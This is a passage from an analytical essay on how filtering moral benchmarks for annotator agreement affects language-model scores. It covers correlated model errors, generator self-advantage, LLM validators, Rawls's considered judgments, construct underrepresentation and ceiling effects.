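Some of that increase may come from replies that were easy to judge. To check the raters, the team had mixed in random replies and close paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own turn, and people agreed most on these. Filtering for agreement tends to keep such extreme cases, as it did in the benchmark on blame.

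A test can also hide disagreement without deleting items, by reducing each item's votes to a majority label. To measure the effect, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how consistently each annotator answers, used the estimate to separate stable opinions from slips, and compared every prediction with each annotator's stable opinion. In toxic comment detection, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

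Part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.73 comes from the ceiling, because a single prediction can't match annotators who hold opposite views. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the model performed badly. It is more useful for estimating how often individual people would object to the model's decisions, while 0.95 is more useful for judging how well the model reproduces majority votes.

Later work tried to predict the disagreement, as in Leonardelli and colleagues' 2023 competition. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues built a system that models each annotator separately, so its users can choose whose votes count. Practitioners who tried it chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the outcomes.

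### Moral dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the distributions of human and model answers to moral questions. The team collected 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer stories in ETHICS. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral dilemma, and the team kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognized as forum posts, to make the tested models less likely to answer from memory. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 individual judgments, an average of 32 each. The filter did not depend on how much readers agreed, so contested dilemmas could stay in.

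The team asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it, then compared two shares:

gap = | share of people who find the behavior acceptable − share of the model's answers that do |

Averaged over all dilemmas, the gap between models and people was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a "council" that drew its answers from several models. The gap was small on dilemmas with a consensus level above 0.9. Near an even split, it was about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models.

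Part of this rise comes from how the gap is calculated. A model that always gives the majority view has a gap of 1 − *c*, which is 0.05 on dilemmas where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. It would earn the best possible score on an ordinary benchmark, yet by this measure it would seem to get much worse as consensus falls. A model that answered by coin toss would show the opposite pattern, with a gap near 0.45 where 95% of people agree.

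Sampling noise also contributes a little. With 32 human judgments and 32 model answers per dilemma, even a model that matched the split of human opinion perfectly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on evenly divided dilemmas and 0.04 where 95% of people agree. On divisive dilemmas, Russo and colleagues measured gaps of 0.3 to 0.34, which lie between the 0.10 expected from sampling alone and the 0.45 expected from a model that always gives the same verdict. The models therefore varied their answers, but much less than people do. Russo and colleagues also observed that even the best models often settled on one verdict in such cases.

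In the first version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) noted that their groups of dilemmas, sorted by consensus level, were almost equal in size. If so, a model that always gave the majority view would have an average gap of about 0.25, which is what the best individual models achieved. The study is therefore good evidence that models fail to reproduce the spread of human opinion, but weaker evidence that they pick the less popular side more often when people are divided, because a model can have a large gap without doing so.

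Unlike the ceiling on single answers, this gap can shrink. By default, the models cited a narrower range of values than people do. When the team had models answer from sampled value profiles, built from the reasons people gave on each topic, alignment improved by 64.3%. A benchmark with one gold label per item can't measure this improvement. The 95% rule that Hendrycks and colleagues applied to the Reddit posts in their own benchmark would remove most of the 1,618 dilemmas, and the models would then appear to agree closely with people.

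### Putting the deleted items back into the score

A model's score on all the candidates is a weighted average of its scores on the kept and the deleted items. If *r* is the retention rate,

full score = *r* × kept score + (1 − *r*) × dropped score.

The amount by which deletion raises the score follows from this:

kept score − full score = (1 − *r*) × (kept score − dropped score).

Deleting items raises a model's average score only if the model does worse on the deleted items than on the kept ones. The rise equals that gap multiplied by the share of items deleted. In the study of Schwartz values, the strict rule removed 38.9% of the texts and raised the average score by 2.3 points, so the models did about 5.9 points worse on the deleted texts than on the kept ones. In the chat-reply example, requiring unanimity would remove three quarters of the items, and the judge does 13 to 17.5 points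 worse on those items, so the rise would be about five times as large as in the Schwartz study.

Deleting items can also lower a score. A model that makes the same mistakes as the generator may agree with labels that people rejected, and so score higher on the deleted items than on those that remain.

Most builders don't report how models score on the deleted items, but the equation still gives limits, because that score must lie between 0% and 100%. ScopeBench kept 76.5% of its candidate norms. Llama 3.1 70B got 98.1% of those right, which contributes 75.0 points to its score on the full set. The deleted norms could add between 0 and 23.5 points, so the full score lies between 75.0% and 98.5%. The true value is unlikely to be at either end, but the published results don't narrow the range.

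Running the model on the deleted norms wouldn't settle the question, because these norms have no agreed answers, only proposed labels that most validators rejected. If the model disagrees with the proposed label on 80% of them, its score on the full benchmark is 93.8% when the opposite label counts as correct and 79.7% when the proposed label does. The opposite label is the better choice where the source was plainly wrong. Where neither label fits, as with some of the hospitality customs, the model's score on the norm means little.

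A benchmark builder could instead score the model against the share of people who favor each label. That avoids choosing one label as correct, but three votes are too few to estimate the share.

The same limits apply to comparisons between models. Suppose model A scores 90% on the kept items and 60% on the deleted ones, while model B scores 88% and 75%. With ScopeBench's retention rate, A's full score is 83% and B's is 85%, so filtering reverses their order. In principle, the deleted norms could reverse the order of any two models whose kept scores differ by less than about 31 points. The 21 models that Liang and colleagues tested all scored within 21 points of each other.

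Reversals on that scale are unlikely, because models that do well on one kind of item usually do well on similar ones. In the Schwartz study, the models' ranking barely changed, but the filter deleted texts almost at random, so it was a weak test. A filter that removes one kind of item, such as customs about respect within the family, could change the ranking more, especially if some models were trained on more text from the cultures that hold those customs.

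### Items that people agree on and models get wrong

An item that people agree on can still be hard for models. All the norms in ScopeBench passed a human vote, nearly all of them unanimously, but models' scores for telling universal norms from specific ones range from 77.1% to 98.1%. GPT-4.1 scored lowest and called 70% of the universal norms specific. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 93.3%, and all six Llama and Mistral models scored at least 97%. General ability doesn't explain that order, and human agreement doesn't either, because every model was tested on the same norms.

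Even when people agree on an item, its difficulty depends on the question. Liang and colleagues had annotators pick the origin of 100 norms from six options: four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". After a third person settled disagreements, the annotators were right on 81%, compared with 94% when they only had to decide whether a norm was universal or specific.

The clearest case of a heavy filter followed by low scores is *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a test built from pairs of images that differ in one detail that matters in a given country. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. A model sees one image at a time, with the name of the country, and classifies the behavior as culturally significant, offensive or neutral.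 It earns credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly.

Annotators from each country, usually three per pair, chose the labels. The team kept a pair if a majority agreed on the labels, neither image was a bad match for its description, both images showed the same norm, and the two images had different labels. This left 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs, or about 39%.

Removing difficult items does not always make a test easy. The best of 21 models on this one, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified only 25.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-5.2 classified 22.7%. Guessing among three labels for each image gives 11%. The filter guarantees that people did better. If at least two of three annotators chose the winning label for each image, at least one of the three must have chosen both winning labels, so the annotators averaged at least 33% and probably much more. This average isn't an independent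 measure of human skill, because the same people set the labels.

The scores are low partly because scoring by pairs is strict. A model that is right on half of the images, with independent errors, is right on both images of a pair only a quarter of the time. The models also had trouble with the pictures. When the team replaced each image with a written description, the best score rose to 45.3% (GPT-5.2). That model still failed more than half of the pairs, so poor vision is only part of the problem.

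The filter removed 61% of the pairs, but many of them may have failed because an image model drew the scene badly. The published total doesn't separate those failures from disagreement over the labels, so it doesn't show how many pairs people disagreed about.

Yerukola and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on about 64,000 machine-generated images of other norms, with written explanations. Its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3.0 Flash's. This suggests that the models lacked knowledge that local people share. Outsiders find the plate with four fish hard because they lack this knowledge. Local validators have it and find the item easy, so a vote among them can't remove that kind of difficulty.

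A study of how models respond to pressure seems to add evidence, but its results are harder to interpret. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 2,000 items from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They then added a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, favored one of the answers. On average, the models switched from wrong answers to right ones at 1.58 times the rate of the reverse on the factual questions, but at only 1.04 times on the moral items.

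To check whether ambiguous items caused this, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on items where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. The ratio stayed close to 1 for moral items, at 0.94, but rose to 1.77 for factual questions. This filter measures agreement among models, not among people. The moral items had already passed the human agreement rules in ETHICS.

Their counts also show how this filter changed the models' accuracy before any pressure. It raised accuracy on the factual questions from 69% to 78%, as expected from the ceiling argument. On the moral items, accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.0%, no better than guessing, although most of the models agreed on every item in the subset.

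That is a strange result for ETHICS. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 averaged 71.0% on the normal test set, while GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 48.6% in this study. If the items were just hard, the models probably wouldn't agree so often. More likely, the conversion to a two-option format went wrong, perhaps by leaving out the question or attaching labels to the wrong options.

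Such a fault would produce the main finding by itself. Both kinds of note push a model away from its first answer, and Kim and Flanigan classify the push as helpful or misleading based only on the benchmark's label. If the labels were unrelated to the models' answers, helpful and misleading notes would work equally well, and the ratio would be about 1 on any subset, however much the models agreed.

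## When the tested model resembles the one that wrote the labels

Deleting items raises a model's score most when that model got the deleted items wrong. If a language model wrote the candidate labels, then by the validators' judgment it got every deleted item wrong. Suppose it labels Maya's refusal to lend her brother money "wrong", and all three validators disagree. The builder deletes the item, so when someone later tests the same model on the finished benchmark, the test leaves out a case the model misjudged. ScopeBench doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its labels came from each norm's source and not from a model that might later be tested.

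### A test with 1,000 items

Suppose a model labels 1,000 scenarios, and 800 of its labels match what most people think. Validators reject the other 200 labels, and the builder deletes those scenarios. If the same model is then tested on the remaining 800 and answers as it labeled them, it scores 100%, although its labels matched the majority view on only 80% of the original set.

Two other models are each right on 850 of the 1,000 items. Model A made 100 of its 150 errors on the deleted items, which leaves 50 errors among the remaining 800 and a score of 93.75%. Model B made only 10 of its errors there, which leaves 140 and a score of 82.5%. Their scores differ by 11 points because A makes more of the generator's mistakes. If a third model, C, is also right on 850 items but its errors are independent of the generator's, about 30 of its 150 errors fall among the deleted fifth of the items,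 and its score stays at about 85%.

In general, let *g* be the share of items the generator labels correctly, *e* a model's error rate on the full set, and *s* the share of its errors that fall on deleted items. Then

score on the kept items = 1 − *e*(1 − *s*) ÷ *g*.

The score rises if *s* is larger than 1 − *g*, the share of items deleted, and falls if it is smaller. The builder could also leave the wrong labels in, or keep the 200 items and correct their labels:

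| Model | Errors shared with the generator | Wrong labels left in | Items deleted | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 200 of 200 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A | 100 of 150 | 85% | 93.75% | 85% |
| C | 30 of 150 | 71% | 85% | 85% |
| B | 10 of 150 | 67% | 82.5% | 85% |

Deletion is better than no check. It narrows the gap between A and B from 18 points to 11, because B no longer loses points for correct answers that contradict a wrong label. But it leaves the generator at 100%, and only the last column shows that the generator is the least accurate of the four. On a moral benchmark, the 200 deleted items are also the ones on which the generator's judgment differs from most people's, and the builder often wanted to find those differences.

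The example assumes that the generator answers consistently. If it repeated its own label only 90% of the time, it would score 90% on the kept items and 74% on the full corrected set. The effect also depends on how the generator produced the labels. In NormAd, where the label came before the story, a rejected item may just be a badly written story, which is little evidence of how the model would judge a good one.

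### How many mistakes models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set (13% expected by chance) and 60% on the second (33% expected by chance). Models from the same company or sharing an architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A builder therefore can't always tell from their names which models resemble the generator.

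Models also tend to share errors in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites earlier work reporting that the usual correlation among human forecasters is 0.1–0.3, but those people answered different questions.

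The 1,000-item example depends on how often two models are wrong on the same item. Kim and colleagues' figures instead measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a moral item with two options, they always do.

The closest evidence on moral items is in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which had three people and several models judge each of 500 items taken from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of the items, but matched one another on 91.2%. With two possible answers, two models disagree only when exactly one of them departs from the human majority. If each departs on 11.4% of the items and the two disagree on 8.8%, both depart on

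(2 × 11.4% − 8.8%) ÷ 2 = 7.0%.

About 61% of one model's departures from the human majority are shared by another model. If the models departed from it independently, the figure would be 11%.

If one of the three models had written the labels and the builder had deleted every item whose label the human majority rejected, that model would score 100%, and each of the other two would rise from about 88.6% to 95.0%. An equally accurate model whose disagreements with people were independent of the labeling model's would stay at 88.6%.

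For example, in one item a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the three models above and both of Google's Gemma models did not. If any of those five had been the generator, the builder would have deleted the item, which would have removed an error from the other four models' results. Two Gemma-based models adapted for Slovene accepted the claim more readily, so the deletion would not have helped them.

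The five annotators, three per item, were of broadly Central European background, so some of their disagreements with the models may reflect an unusual panel rather than model error. A filter would delete those items too, so they count toward the effect on scores, but they are weak evidence that the models misjudge what people in general think.

Models also resemble one another in their moral preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* had GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models choose among six moral concerns. The models consistently favored care and fairness and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. If validators put loyalty first on an item, all of these models might misjudge it, but the study didn't compare the models' choices with people's.

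Models from different companies can make similar errors. Chetvergov and colleagues found eight confusions between Schwartz values that recurred across models, such as labeling a text about equal treatment for everyone as one about kindness to people close to oneself. Errors were only slightly more similar within model families than between them (0.634 against 0.621, where 1 means the same pattern). Excluding the family of the model that wrote the labels from a ranking would therefore remove only part of the bias.

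### Do model-written tests favor the models that wrote them?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this directly, but none uses moral items. Their results conflict, partly because they used different methods to build their answer keys.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the seven models' average score. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on tests written by people, and 0.058 higher on its own language test. The team traced the advantage to the topics a model chooses, its writing style, and its wrong labels, which it tends to repeat when tested. Wrong labels made up 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

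Those wrong labels had stayed in the answer key, as in the third column of the table above. Deleting them would help the other models, which would no longer lose points for correct answers. It wouldn't lower the generator's score, because the questions it got wrong would be deleted too.

Deleting wrong labels also doesn't remove the advantage a model can get from a test's topics and style. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, mostly in languages with little training data, and then score all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first, and its advantage shrank but did not disappear when an independent program did the scoring. These tests have no labels for validators to reject, so the remaining advantage comes from the texts. Each model tended to write repetitive text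 in its own style, which it then translated better than the others did.

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) tests free-text answers in Khmer against reference answers written by models. Replacing one family's references lowered the score of the model that had written them by 0.03–0.05, while replacing another family's changed it by less than 0.01. Models from the first family that had written no references also scored lower.

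Other results suggest a small effect or none. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a setup close to the deletion case. Models wrote 16,669 items, and automatic checks and a model judge removed those that were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, leaving 14,893. The advantage on tests written by a model's own family was "measurable but typically modest", and not always positive. This advantage is the model's accuracy on its own family's items minus its accuracy on other families' items, so a family that writes hard questions can appear to have no advantage even if it has one.

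For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen-Plus write questions about industrial engineering, which people then reviewed. To check whether these questions favored Qwen models, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 questions from the same source texts as 300 of Qwen-Plus's and tested 12 models on both sets. Compared with the other ten models, the two Qwen models did 2.6 points worse on the Qwen-written questions, with an uncertainty range from 6.4 points worse to 1.1 points better. No Claude model took the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude-written questions favor Claude models.

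This is good evidence against a large advantage when the answers come from documents. Qwen-Plus wrote each answer from a source text, so the answer key mostly reflects that text. A generator labeling Maya's refusal has no document to consult, so the label is its own judgment, which it is likely to repeat when tested. A moral benchmark like this should therefore give its generator a larger advantage than *IndustrialKnowEval* did, but none of these experiments measures how much larger.

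A small average gap can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests how well models use software tools. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by a model from their own family. But glm-5.1 scored 71.9 on its family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, which lifted its overall score to 50.3. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model. Two other models did almost 20 points worse on their own family's tasks, so much of this variation may come from task difficulty or chance. Because several families wrote tasks, the team could rank every model on tasks from other families, which a benchmark with a single generator doesn't allow.

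### When the validators are models too

If models check the labels, the shared mistakes stay in the test as gold labels. The main evidence is *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the survey of annotator disagreement with the same main title. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had checked the feedback from six of the models, and their checks served as the standard for comparison.

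Most validators recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 validators missed the same 26% of the invalid cases (a chart caption in the paper gives about 29%), and only 2% were caught by all 14. Combining their votes helped little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid cases, and a rule that rejected feedback once four validators objected caught 30.9%.

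At these rates, a majority vote on the 1,000-item example would remove about 38 of the generator's 200 errors, leaving roughly one gold label in six wrong. The four-objection rule would remove 62 errors, but also 36 correct labels, because it accepted only 95.5% of valid feedback. Deleting every item that drew even one objection would still leave 52 errors and could remove up to 336 of the 800 correct labels, because the 14 validators unanimously recognized only 58% of the valid cases. These rates are for feedback on code, which has fairly clear right answers, and they could be better or worse for moral labels.

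*Agreement Is Not Alignment* provides figures for a rough estimate on moral items. Suppose one of its three leading models writes the labels, a second checks them, and the builder keeps only the items on which they agree. This removes 8.8% of the items, half of which have labels that the human majority supports. Among the items kept, 7.6% have labels that the human majority rejects, down from 11.4% before the check. On those items, other models gain points if they differ from people in the same way and lose points if they side with people. Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for a factual test. Using that key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the answers, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

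Using models to check labels doesn't always go this badly. In the Schwartz study, people accepted most of the labels that two models had agreed on, though that filter was unusually strict.

Benchmark builders can also use the tested models' own results to decide which items to delete. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 models on spotting flaws in conversations and removed the items the models found hardest, because a human audit had found the wrong labels concentrated among them. On a moral test, the same rule would also delete correctly labeled items that most models misjudge, and those items show where the models share a departure from human judgment. The agreement filter that Kim and Flanigan used avoids this because it ignores whether the models' shared answer matches the label.

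## What a test of agreed cases can and cannot measure

Builders who drop contested items often do it on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues give it as their first design choice for ETHICS, whose examples are "not ambiguous moral dilemmas". The case for this choice has three premises:

- An accuracy score needs an answer to every item that the builder can defend.
- Where people are seriously divided, a builder has no business picking a side and taking points from models that pick the other.
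- When a model gets an agreed case wrong, something is wrong with the model.

ETHICS illustrates the last premise. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, an early language model, to score how pleasant a situation is. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. People can see that these scores are wrong without a theory of well-being. An item that divides people can't expose a fault as clearly, because a defender of the model can reply that it agreed with some of those people.

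### How far the other two premises go

Accuracy requires a defensible answer because it counts matches with a key. Other scores don't, such as the one Russo's team used to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. Agreement alone doesn't make an answer defensible. ETHICS counts "I broke into a building" as wrong, although the speaker could be a firefighter on a rescue. Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers to assume ordinary circumstances and take the text to contain everything that matters. This convention is sensible, but the label is defensible only under it, and a model that answers for the rare exception is marked wrong.

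A benchmark builder who doesn't want to pick sides has good reason not to give a disputed item a gold label, but less reason to delete it. The builder can keep the item and leave it out of the accuracy score, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their thousand disputed Reddit stories.

Deleting divided items also doesn't make a builder neutral, because the choice of validators affects which disputes show up at all. The label "universal" in ScopeBench commits its builders to the view that some protections bind everybody, whatever the local custom. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions contest this, but if all three validators accept it, the dispute won't show up in their votes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) raises a similar objection to the moral questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, asking "moral according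 to whom?" and doubting that a few annotators can stand in for a "general" moral faculty. Still, a builder who deletes divided items imposes less than one who labels them.

### Rawls's considered judgments

Moral philosophers also test their theories against cases and leave some cases out. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed collecting the judgments that sensible people make without consciously applying a theory, and looking for principles that would reproduce them. He counted only "considered judgments", which must, among other conditions, feel certain to the person making them. Philosophers who borrow the term often mean little more than a judgment made confidently, calmly and impartially. A defender of filtering can say that a benchmark does the same when it drops doubtful items.

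One judge's confidence, however, doesn't justify a filter on agreement between judges. Suppose one of Maya's validators is certain that she wronged her brother and the other two are certain that she did not. A unanimity rule deletes the item, even though all three are confident. If all three instead find it a close call but lean slightly toward "not wrong", the item passes.

Another condition in the 1951 paper gives the defender better support, because it concerns agreement. If a third of competent judges decide a type of case one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts counts as a considered judgment. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. He also prefers cases that are not especially difficult and that come up in ordinary life. The design of ETHICS fits these criteria.

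But a vote among three validators doesn't meet his other conditions. He excludes hypothetical cases, and almost every benchmark item is hypothetical. He requires a careful inquiry into the facts and a hearing for everyone concerned, but Maya's brother is never heard. The agreement must also hold among competent judges in general and at different times, which three votes on one afternoon can't establish.

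What Rawls does with the judgments afterward matters more. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, a principle has to pass four tests:

1. It reproduces the considered judgments.
2. Competent judges come to accept it after open discussion.
3. It settles existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all of them can accept. Rawls's example is the long dispute over punishment.
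4. When it conflicts with some of the considered judgments, people who think it over sometimes give up the judgment and keep the principle.

Agreed cases belong to Rawls's first test. A model that scored 100% on a filtered benchmark would have passed something like it, but the filter deletes the cases needed for the third test. Rawls compares the third test to the requirement that a scientific theory predict facts nobody knew when it was proposed. His method supports starting from agreed cases but counts against stopping there.

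The fourth test shows that agreed verdicts can be wrong. Rawls observes that people often blame others for traits they could not have avoided, and withdraw the blame when somebody points this out. In a filtered benchmark, the mistaken verdict could become the gold label, and a model that avoided the mistake would lose a point.

The parallel with Rawls is limited because he wanted to justify principles, while a benchmark only has to measure a model, not settle the dispute over punishment. For a model, the counterpart of his third test would be to recognize that a case is disputed and identify the merits of each side.

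### Construct underrepresentation

Psychologists call the quality that a test is meant to measure its *construct*. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treated the validity of a test as a question about what its scores mean and how people use them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which applies this idea to tests of values in AI, explains that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from scores, not of the test itself. One of the main threats to validity is *construct underrepresentation*, which a ChemEd X glossary entry for chemistry teachers defines as a failure to measure important aspects of the construct.

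The same filtered items can therefore be valid for one claim and inadequate for another. ETHICS aims to test whether models predict "widespread moral judgments", and filtering for agreement suits that aim. The paper's introduction also says that nobody can yet measure a system's grasp of "general human values". As a measure of that grasp, the test omits at least three abilities.

The test doesn't measure whether a model recognizes that people disagree about some moral questions. Every item has an answer that nearly all validators accept, so a model that treats every moral question as settled loses no points for doing so.

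A test of agreed cases hardly measures how a model weighs conflicting values. ETHICS does include some conflicts. In one item, someone asks a person to walk the dog, and the model must decide whether the dog's walk 30 minutes ago is a reasonable excuse not to. But an item stays only if people agree which consideration wins, which removes the close conflicts. Maya's case, which sets her brother's need against her right to her own savings, would probably be removed too.

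The test also gives no credit for answering differently across cultures. With one gold label per item, a model scores best by giving everyone the same answer, even on an item like the care-home example, where one group accepts the label and another rejects it.

Keeping only the items that validators agree on almost inevitably leaves a gap in what a benchmark covers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its construct or "only an easily measurable subset", and the agreed items are the easily measurable ones. They also give stable scores, which can make a test look better than it is, because a benchmark can return the same score repeatedly while leaving out part of its construct (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

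Leaving something out of a test is a fault only if the test is presented as covering it, and readers often can't tell what a benchmark is supposed to cover. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of the concept they tested or none at all. *Position* (2026), an audit of moral benchmarks that includes ETHICS, identifies another missing ability, moral salience, which means noticing that a situation raises a moral question. This gap would exist even without filtering, because a model asked "is this wrong?" doesn't have to notice the moral question itself.

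### Scores near the ceiling

A test has a *ceiling effect* when so many test-takers score near the top that it no longer separates them. In 2020, the best score on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS was 90.4%, from a model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on the dataset. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, scored 73.3%. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models on ETHICS, and *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the dataset, give scores for newer models without such training. The table adds the 500 ETHICS items that *Agreement Is Not Alignment* selected for their moral substance.

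| Source | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *ProMoral-Bench* | GPT-4.1, plain question | 94.6% |
| *ProMoral-Bench* | GPT-4.1, ten prompting methods | 89.3–96.0% |
| *ProMoral-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4, plain question | 93.7% |
| *JETHICS*, everyday morality | GPT-4o | 94.3% |
| *JETHICS*, virtues | GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3–88.9% |

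Differences between models are now smaller than the effect of the prompt. *ProMoral-Bench* gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a role to answer in, and they scored 93.5%, 92.7% and 92.3%, a spread of 1.2 points. Changing only the prompt changed GPT-4.1's score by 6.7 points. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so there is probably even less room for improvement now.

Errors in the answer key further reduce the room for scores to improve. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) cites a study that found an average label error rate of 3.3% in some of the most widely used machine-learning datasets. If ETHICS had the same error rate, a model that was always right would score 96.7%, less than a point above GPT-4.1's best result.

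The 44.5% for virtues overstates the room for improvement, because much of the shortfall comes from the scoring. A model gets credit only if it judges every related example correctly. If each group has five traits, as in ETHICS, a model that is right on 85% of the individual traits would get all five right about 44% of the time. GPT-4o's 94.3% on everyday morality strengthens the suspicion that a faulty conversion produced its near-chance score in Kim and Flanigan's test.

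The 500 selected items look harder, since the leading models score below 90% on them. But pairs of annotators gave the same final label only 88.1% of the time. If the annotators voted independently, a new person from the same background would match the majority label on between 88% and 93% of the items, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few items or spread over many. The models are already at the lower end of that range, and a score of 100% would mean predicting one small panel's labels better than another person from the same background could.

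Most models now pass tests of agreed cases, so a pass is weak evidence of sound moral judgment, though a failure is still strong evidence against it. Suppose that a model with sound judgment passes an easy test 99% of the time, and a model without it passes 90% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 52%, while a failure lowers it to 9%.

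### The same verdict for different reasons

Two people can agree that Maya did nothing wrong, one because of her freedom and the other because of her brother's bad record with money. A test of verdicts gives them the same score. Russo and colleagues compared the reasons that models and Reddit users gave for their verdicts, sorting the values mentioned into 60 groups. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions for the models and 35.2% for the people. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models cite mostly the same values as people but draw on a narrower range. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's.

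People's reasons were more varied than models' at every consensus level, including on the dilemmas that a strict agreement filter would keep. On a scale where 0 means that every reason cites the same value and 1 means an even spread, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Part of this gap is expected, because the human reasons for each dilemma came from about 32 different people, while a single model answered repeatedly. A classifier extracted the values, so the figures also depend on how well it handles both terse Reddit comments and polished model prose.

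*Agreement Is Not Alignment* avoids some of these problems by having people and models choose their reasons from the same fixed lists. One item asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

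The difference could matter in new cases. A model that rejects excuses because they mention something wicked might also reject a good one, such as "No, because somebody stole my wallet." The study didn't test this, and its own figures suggest some caution about how far apart people and models are:

| | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday verdicts (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
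| Principles behind verdicts on duties (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with an excuse (agreement) | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Reason for a justice verdict (agreement) | 73% | 65% | 76% |

Overlap is the number of principles both respondents chose, divided by the number either chose. People agree with models less than they agree with one another in every row, but the gap is modest and nearly vanishes for the principles behind duties. The clearest finding is that the models agree closely with one another, giving one fairly uniform account of why things are wrong, while people give several.

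Defenders of verdict tests can object to scoring models on their stated reasons, since a model may produce them after reaching its answer. The study also acknowledges that stated reasons don't reveal what caused an answer. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors (2026), writing in *Nature*, describe a related "facsimile problem", in which models may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) still argues that evaluators should assess the quality of reasoning rather than the accuracy of verdicts, and whether an answer is reasonable and consistent rather than whether it matches a single true answer. Both positions imply that matching verdicts is weak evidence of moral understanding, but they differ on how much a model's explanation strengthens that evidence.

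### Sorting norms and acting on them

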